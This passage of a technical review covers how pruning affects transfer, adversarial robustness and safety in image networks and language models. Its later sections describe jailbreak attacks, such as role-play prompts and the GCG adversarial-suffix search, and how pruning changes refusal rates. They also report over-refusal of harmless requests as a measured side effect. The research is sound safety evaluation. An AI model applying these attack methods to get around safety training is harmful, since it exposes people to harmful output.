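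Fu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Tickets Can Transfer Better*, tested whether this advantage remains after pruning. They pretrained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, either naturally or with PGD adversarial examples, and extracted sparse subnetworks that they call natural tickets and robust tickets, respectively. They chose which weights to keep by one-shot magnitude pruning, by iterative magnitude pruning, or by learning which of the fixed pretrained weights to use for the new task. In iterative pruning, they trained between rounds on either ImageNet or the new task, using adversarial examples for the robust tickets.

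After one-shot or iterative pruning, they adapted the tickets with linear or full fine-tuning. With one-shot pruning and full fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, robust tickets were more accurate than natural ones by 1.95 points for ResNet-50 at 70% sparsity and by 2.38 points for ResNet-18 at 99%. With linear fine-tuning, the advantage for ResNet-50 exceeded 11.75 points at sparsities up to 92%. Linear fine-tuning cannot change the pretrained features, so this larger difference fits the idea that adversarial pretraining makes them more general.

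Robust tickets also did better than natural ones at labelling each pixel of a photograph. They kept their advantage when pruning removed rows, kernels or whole channels, though it shrank as the removed pieces became larger. Pretraining with random noise instead of PGD examples gave a smaller benefit. When ResNet-50 was pruned iteratively for CIFAR-100, natural tickets did better than robust ones above 95% sparsity. Fu and colleagues suggest that too few pretrained weights remain at that sparsity for robust pretraining to help much, while the natural model still benefits from its higher accuracy on ImageNet.

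One-shot pruning applies the same rule to both pretrained models, so these gains come mainly from the pretraining, not from a better way of choosing weights. The comparison somewhat favours the robust tickets because Fu and colleagues picked the best strength of adversarial pretraining for each task.

### When robust tickets help

Across twelve tasks with linear fine-tuning of ResNet-18, robust tickets were better than natural tickets on seven, about equal on three and worse on two at high sparsity. Fu and colleagues link this to how much each data set differs from ImageNet, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of the features that a standard network computes for two sets of images, and a higher value means a larger difference. Robust tickets were better on the six data sets with the highest FID, from CIFAR-10 (205) to Cars (151). They matched natural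 tickets or did worse only on data sets with a low FID.

Fu and colleagues conclude that robust tickets transfer better because they cope better with such domain gaps. But FID combines differences in subject and image quality. CIFAR-10 contains animals and vehicles that also appear in ImageNet, and its high FID may largely reflect its tiny, blurred images. Pets has an FID of 173 even though ImageNet covers many cat and dog breeds. The correlation may therefore show that adversarial training helps more with unfamiliar image quality than with unfamiliar subjects.

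### Whether the adapted networks stay robust

Fu and colleagues also attacked networks that they had pruned iteratively and adapted to a new task. Each cell gives accuracy on unaltered images, then accuracy under attack.

| Network | Sparsity | Robust ticket | Natural ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20% | 96.30% / 55.83% | 95.79% / 27.89% |
| ResNet-18 | 59% | 96.34% / 53.90% | 95.47% / 25.71% |
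| ResNet-18 | 79% | 96.13% / 51.93% | 95.00% / 23.43% |
| ResNet-18 | 89% | 95.31% / 47.69% | 94.74% / 19.90% |
| ResNet-50 | 20% | 97.60% / 67.40% | 96.66% / 42.66% |
| ResNet-50 | 59% | 97.05% / 65.62% | 96.71% / 40.34% |
| ResNet-50 | 79% | 96.62% / 60.59% | 96.20% / 36.30% |
| ResNet-50 | 89% | 95.72% / 55.32% | 95.77% / 30.79% |

The robust tickets were 24 to 29 points more accurate under attack than the natural tickets at every sparsity. Heavier pruning reduced accuracy under attack far more than clean accuracy. Between 20% and 89% sparsity, the robust ResNet-50 tickets lost 12.1 points under attack but only 1.9 points on unaltered images. The natural tickets lost almost as much under attack, 11.9 points, so adversarial pretraining raised accuracy under attack but did not slow its decline.

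The absolute figures are weak evidence of real security, because Fu and colleagues don't report the attack's type or strength. The attack was probably mild, since naturally trained networks usually score close to 0% under PGD at the standard CIFAR-10 perturbation limit, and these natural tickets scored 20% to 43%. Iterative pruning of the robust tickets also included adversarial training, in one version on the new task itself, so some of their resistance may not have come from ImageNet pretraining.

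Adversarial pretraining also did not improve every kind of reliability. Fu and colleagues tested how well the adapted networks distinguished familiar images from ones unlike their training data, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Robust ResNet-50 tickets scored higher than natural ones at all four sparsities. For ResNet-18, the natural tickets scored higher, with 0.80 against 0.66 for the robust ticket at 89% sparsity.

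## Pruning, attack resistance and transfer in language models

Text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way an image's pixel values can, so an attacker adds or replaces whole words or tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). Developers also train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around this training. Robustness in a chat model therefore includes refusing such requests under attack as well as answering correctly.

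Because retraining is so expensive, developers often prune a language model once and don't retrain it. Damage that fine-tuning would repair in an image network can therefore remain in the finished language model. Two common methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, run a small sample of text through the model to decide which weights to remove. Wanda scores each weight by its absolute value times the typical size of its input, while SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate.

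### Model size and robustness

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested whether larger language models resist attacks better. They made text classifiers from Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. One of their attacks, GCG, uses gradients to search for ten tokens that change the model's answer when appended to a text. They counted only examples the model had classified correctly before the attack, so a weak model's ordinary mistakes did not count as lost robustness.

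On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam detection, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference on a task that compared the lengths of two words. Results for the Qwen2.5 classifiers were similarly mixed. Only the chat versions of Qwen2.5, which had to refuse harmful requests, became steadily more robust with size. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the chat models' earlier safety training.

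Adversarial training made models of every size more robust. Each round added 200 newly attacked texts to a pool and trained the model on 1,000 examples, some attacked and some clean. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation in total because each example took more. Larger models also resisted the attack better when the added tokens were moved from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through. No model reliably resisted the attack when the tokens came at the beginning.

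These results do not establish what pruning does, because none of the models was a pruned copy of another. The scaling studies of image models have the same limitation. The findings on adversarial training also don't apply to a model that isn't retrained after pruning.

### Removing half of the weights

Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Compressed Trust*, compared pruned models with separately trained models of about the same size. They pruned three 13-billion-parameter models (LLaMA-2, LLaMA-2 Chat and Vicuna) by setting two weights in every group of four to zero, without retraining, and also tested the 7-billion-parameter model from each family. The table shows the results for LLaMA-2 Chat as changes from the dense 13-billion-parameter model, in points on a scale from 0 to 100. Higher scores are better on every test.

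| Test | Dense 7B | Magnitude pruning | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | −6.4 | −19.2 | −13.3 | −17.9 |
| Adversarial wording (AdvGLUE++) | +9.1 | +9.0 | +3.1 | +2.4 |
| Unfamiliar inputs | +8.4 | −7.5 | −7.9 | −14.3 |
| Misleading examples in the prompt | −9.4 | −14.3 | −16.8 | −16.4 |
| Recognising immoral actions | −5.5 | −40.2 | −14.8 | −31.8 |
| Fairness | +6.1 | −2.7 | +1.4 | +6.2 |
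| Avoiding toxic text | −1.1 | −31.6 | −10.2 | −31.7 |
| Privacy | +3.3 | −6.3 | −7.2 | −14.7 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | −7.7 | −22.3 | −10.6 | −5.0 |

With magnitude pruning or SparseGPT, the pruned model did worse than the dense 7-billion-parameter model on all nine tests, and with Wanda it did better on only two. Ye and colleagues found the opposite in image networks, where pruning a wide network gave a better small network than training one from scratch. But they continued adversarial training while they pruned, whereas the language model was not retrained, which probably explains much of the damage.

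The losses also depended on the model. Pruning raised Vicuna's fairness score by 22 to 28 points and improved its toxicity score by 9 to 12. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, was much safer. At 8 bits per weight, which saves about as much memory as removing half the weights, no score fell by more than three points.

The gains on AdvGLUE++ are weak evidence of better attack resistance. The test counts refusals as wrong answers, so a model can score higher just by refusing less often.

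### Light pruning and jailbreaks

Much lighter pruning can make a chat model refuse more harmful requests. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) used Wanda to remove 10%, 20% or 30% of the attention-layer weights in three models with 7 billion parameters, without retraining them. They placed each of 225 harmful requests in ten jailbreak prompts, some using role-play, and recorded how often each model refused.

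LLaMA-2 Chat refused more often as sparsity rose to 20%, with an average gain of 8.5% across five categories of request. At 30%, it refused less often than before pruning. Vicuna also improved up to 20% sparsity, but Mistral Instruct hardly changed. LLaMA-2 Chat had received the most safety training, and Mistral Instruct was the least resistant before pruning. Light pruning therefore seems to strengthen safety behaviour that a model already has. Hasan and colleagues attribute the effect to regularisation and report that the pruned models' attention was less distracted by the jailbreak's cover story.

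Their other two tests are less convincing. When they put requests from a public collection into the same jailbreak prompts, the number of successful attacks on LLaMA-2 Chat, out of 5,720, fell from 21 to 14 at 20% sparsity, then rose to 25 at 30%. They also ran GCG on ten requests, and it succeeded four times against the dense model, five times at 10% sparsity, four at 20%, zero at 30% and four at 40%. They call the result at 30% statistically significant (p = 0.03), but it is the best of four comparisons on ten requests, and the improvement disappeared at the next sparsity level.

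The gains Hasan's group found and the losses Hong's group found can both be real, because the two groups pruned very different amounts. Attention layers hold about a third of the weights in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, so 20% sparsity in those layers removes only about 6% of the whole model. Hong's group removed about half of the weights. The results from Hasan's group had already turned negative at 30% attention sparsity, which removes about 10% of the model.

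### Separating refusal from lost ability

A pruned model can produce less harmful text either because it refuses more often or because it can no longer write a useful answer. Suppose a dense model receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 70 and answers 30. After pruning, it still refuses 70, but it answers only 10 and replies to the other 20 with nonsense. The share of harmful requests it answers has fallen from 30% to 10%, even though it refuses no more often.

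Hasan and colleagues guarded against this mistake by counting irrelevant and inadequate answers as successful jailbreaks, so nonsense could not raise the refusal rate. They also found little loss of ability at 20% sparsity, where LLaMA-2 Chat's accuracy fell from 48.3% to 47.5% on MMLU and from 19.7% to 18.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These benchmarks do not measure whether the pruned model refused more harmless requests.

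Hong and colleagues counted any reply outside the expected set of answers as a refusal, though they acknowledged that such a reply may mean only that the model did not understand the question. In their privacy test, they scored refusals as safe. The pruned versions of LLaMA-2 without chat training gained 3.9 to 10.1 points on that test but lost 18 to 26 points on MMLU, so lost ability may account for some of the apparent gain in privacy.

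Later results show that a model's ability is a poor predictor of its safety. In *UniComp*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) removed half of the weights from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, either by unstructured pruning or by removing two weights from every group of four (2:4). The table shows each pruned model's scores as a share of the dense model's. The safety score combines resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of harmful requests and willingness to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous.

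| Model and method | Knowledge | Multi-step reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, Wanda, unstructured | 83.7% | 40.2% | 100.7% |
| LLaMA, Wanda, 2:4 | 61.1% | 30.7% | 95.7% |
| LLaMA, SparseGPT, unstructured | 85.5% | 47.5% | 100.9% |
| LLaMA, SparseGPT, 2:4 | 67.7% | 29.9% | 99.1% |
| Qwen, Wanda, unstructured | 90.4% | 79.2% | 76.7% |
| Qwen, Wanda, 2:4 | 82.8% | 50.5% | 89.3% |
| Qwen, SparseGPT, unstructured | 93.4% | 76.5% | 78.3% |
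| Qwen, SparseGPT, 2:4 | 85.2% | 46.8% | 92.3% |

Unstructured pruning cut LLaMA's reasoning score by more than half but did not lower its safety score. Qwen kept more of its abilities but lost over a fifth of its safety score. Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, the rank correlation between retained performance and retained safety was essentially zero (−0.04).

Qwen's safety score was higher with 2:4 pruning than with unstructured pruning, although 2:4 pruning damaged its abilities more. The score may have been higher because the more damaged model was less able to give a useful answer to a harmful request. To test this, researchers would have to report refusals, harmful answers and incoherent answers separately.

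Combined scores make such differences harder to see. *LLMCBench* (2024) combines the shares of robustness (R) and truthfulness (T) that a model retains into one score, √((R² + T²)/2). A model that keeps all its robustness but only 60% of its truthfulness scores 82%, the same as a model that keeps 82% of each.

### Defences that use or withstand pruning

Pruning can also target harmful behaviour. Si, Li and colleagues (*Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, 2026) removed about 3% of the weights in three Mistral models, choosing weights that contributed more to unsafe replies than to safe ones. They pruned in small steps, reassessing the model after each one. For the smallest model, they also tried removing 3% evenly in a single pass. The last column is a quality score for ordinary conversations, out of 10.

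| Model | Unsafe replies | Harmless requests refused | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, dense | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| Mistral-7B, single pass | 11.2% | 36.3% | 2.70 |
| Mistral-7B, in steps | 1.2% | 46.0% | 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo, dense | 24.2% | 17.7% | 8.78 |
| Mistral-Nemo, in steps | 4.3% | 25.3% | 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small, dense | 15.8% | 16.3% | 8.90 |
| Mistral-Small, in steps | 3.8% | 24.3% | 8.06 |

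Pruning in a single pass halved the number of unsafe replies but ruined the model's ordinary conversation, so the apparent safety gain may be largely due to lost ability. Pruning in steps preserved most of the quality, but Mistral-7B then refused twice as many harmless requests, so part of its improvement comes from a greater tendency to refuse anything that sounds dangerous. Refusals of harmless requests increased less in the two larger models.

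Mistral-7B gained almost nothing from the general pruning in Hasan and colleagues' experiments. Both groups removed only a few percent of its weights, so which weights they removed mattered far more than how many.

A pruned language model can give fewer harmful answers without refusing more often. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that pruning aimed at harmful output raised refusal rates in models with safety training but lowered them in models without it. The refusal rate alone can therefore be a misleading measure of how harmful a pruned model is.

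Other defences try to preserve refusals when someone prunes the model. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) explain in *Addition by Subtraction* that safety behaviour can depend on a small share of a model's weights. During fine-tuning, their method gradually switches off the parts that refusals depend on most and trains the rest of the model to keep refusing. It switches these parts off only temporarily, because the aim is to spread safety behaviour more widely, not to shrink the model.

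Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested four models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Their method cut the success rate of some attacks by up to 90%, with little effect on general ability. It also helped against jailbreak prompts not used in training. This suggests that a model can relearn safety behaviour using other weights with further training, which ordinary one-time pruning does not provide. The defence does not cover attackers who fine-tune the model. *Mask2Shield* (2026) also addresses attackers who remove parts of a model instead of changing its prompt.

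*Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) proposes a pruning method that detects adversarial prompts and, when it finds one, protects the parts of the model that support safety. At a pruning ratio of 30%, LLaMA-2-7B, Qwen-2.5-14B and Gemma-3-12B refused more jailbreak prompts with this method than with a similar one that lacked the protection. The improvement reached 50% for the same amount of computation.

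### Three levels of pruning in BERT

Research on transfer began with much smaller models. In *Compressing BERT*, Gordon, Duh and Andrews (2020) studied BERT, an early language model that developers fine-tune for tasks such as classifying sentences. They removed the smallest 10% to 90% of its weights over 10,000 steps of pre-training, continued pre-training for another 90,000 steps, and then fine-tuned the remaining weights on five language tasks.

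Pruning a weight deletes its learned value and prevents the model from using it again. To separate these effects, Gordon and colleagues trained a second set of models in which the same weights started at zero but could change during fine-tuning. The table shows average accuracy on the five tasks.

| Sparsity | Pre-training loss | Weights fixed at zero | Weights free to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.82 | 87.2% | 87.3% |
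| 30% | 1.86 | 87.1% | 86.9% |
| 40% | 1.93 | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| 60% | 2.25 | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| 70% | 2.62 | 83.9% | 84.9% |
| 80% | 3.44 | 81.1% | 82.5% |
| 90% | 5.83 | 73.4% | 77.9% |

Pruning up to 30% or 40% of the weights hardly affected pre-training or transfer. At medium sparsity, accuracy began to fall, and letting the pruned weights train again did not help. The model had enough weights to fit the new tasks but had lost useful information from pre-training, which the much smaller data sets for those tasks could not replace.

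At 70% sparsity and above, freeing the weights recovered some of the lost accuracy, most of all on the two tasks with the most training data. On one of these, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, accuracy at 90% sparsity was 81.1% with fixed weights and 87.5% with free ones. Gordon and colleagues conclude that heavily pruned models also have too few weights to fit large data sets. However, the models with free weights trained for 13 to 15 epochs and the others for only three, so longer training may explain part of the recovery. This difference also strengthens the result at medium sparsity, where even the longer training did not help.

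Which weights remained mattered more than how many. Removing 40% of the weights at random lowered average accuracy to 81.2%, about as far as removing the smallest 80% did. Fine-tuning BERT before pruning did not help, because it changed fewer than 6% of the choices about which weights to remove.

### Pruning laws for large language models

Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, looked for a formula that predicts how much performance pruning removes. They pruned ten models with 1.3 to 30 billion parameters by 10% to 90% and fitted

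L = L₀ · P₀ · (1 − r)^α,

where L₀ is the dense model's score, L is the pruned model's score and r is the share removed. A larger α means a faster decline. P₀ adjusts the starting level of the curve. The table gives the fitted values, averaged over three pruning methods, and the share of the original score that they predict at r = 0.5.

| Tasks | α | P₀ | Score kept at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
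| "Reasoning" (five multiple-choice tests) | 0.22 | 0.95 | 82% |
| Language modelling | 0.73 | 0.76 | 46% |
| Question answering (CoQA) | 2.42 | 1.45 | 27% |

For example, the dense LLaMA-13B scored 67% on the reasoning tests and 66% on question answering. With half of the model removed, the formula predicts 0.67 × 0.95 × 0.5^0.22 = 55% for reasoning and 0.66 × 1.45 × 0.5^2.42 = 18% for question answering.

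Much of this contrast may come from the test formats. Two of the reasoning tests offer two answers per question and the other three mostly offer four, so random guessing scores about 35% on average. A model that had lost all ability would still keep about half of LLaMA-13B's score. The predicted fall from 67% to 55% leaves only about 61% of the original advantage over guessing. CoQA requires written answers, so guessing scores almost nothing. In a separate experiment on a 20-billion-parameter model, α was 3.53 for CoQA but only 0.52 for a multiple-choice question-answering test.

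The formula also fails at low sparsity. At r = 0.1 it predicts that question answering will improve by 12%, because the curve cannot fit a score that stays level and then drops sharply. Sengupta and colleagues also warn against relying on it above 70% to 80% pruning, where scores approach random guessing.

The pruning method also matters. Fitted separately for each method, the formula predicted that a model would keep 88% of its average score after losing half of its individual weights, 63% after a similar reduction in layer width and 49% after losing half of its layers. The last estimate is rough because the formula explained only about a fifth of the variation in results for layer removal.

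### Knowledge, reasoning and fine-tuning

The pruning laws seem to contradict the *UniComp* results, in which reasoning was fragile and knowledge was resilient, but the two teams use these words differently. Sengupta and colleagues' "reasoning" tests include ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA. Von Rad and colleagues count these as knowledge tests and use "reasoning" mainly to mean working through a problem in several steps.

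Pruning severely impaired this kind of reasoning. After Wanda removed half of LLaMA-3.1-8B's weights, accuracy fell from 76.8% to 19.5% on GSM8K and from 30.2% to 7.6% on harder mathematics problems. Accuracy on MMLU, which tests knowledge, fell from 61.4% to 40.6%. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the model kept about 43% of its advantage over guessing there, compared with about 25% of its GSM8K score. Knowledge held up better than reasoning, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

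Part of the accuracy loss comes from the calibration text, which is used to choose which weights to remove. By default, Wanda and SparseGPT use general web text. When von Rad and colleagues used reasoning problems instead, a pruned LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 36.9% to 55% at the same sparsity. These problems included some from GSM8K, so they closely matched the test. The choice of calibration images made a similar difference in vision models.

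Pruned models may also cope better when the prompt supplies the information they need. Jaiswal et al. (2024), in *Compressing LLMs*, found that models with at least half their weights removed could still retrieve facts from a given text and summarise it well. However, performance on CoQA, which also supplies a passage, collapsed in the pruning-law experiments. Those experiments included removing layers and whole rows and columns, which may be more damaging.

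Retraining restores some abilities more than others. Von Rad and colleagues tested Minitron-Width, a narrower version of LLaMA-3.1-8B with about half its parameters, trained to imitate the original. It kept 95% of the original's knowledge score, 61% of its reasoning score and 45% of its instruction-following score. A version pruned with SparseGPT and not retrained kept less of the knowledge (86%) and reasoning (48%) scores, but 88% of the instruction-following score.

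There is less evidence on whether large pruned models can still learn new tasks. Sengupta and colleagues found that fine-tuning after pruning slowed the decline in language modelling, reducing α from 0.73 to 0.47. But they fine-tuned only on Wikipedia text, and one of their two language-modelling tests also used Wikipedia text. Their results show that a pruned model can recover a familiar skill, whereas Gordon and colleagues tested how well BERT learned new ones.
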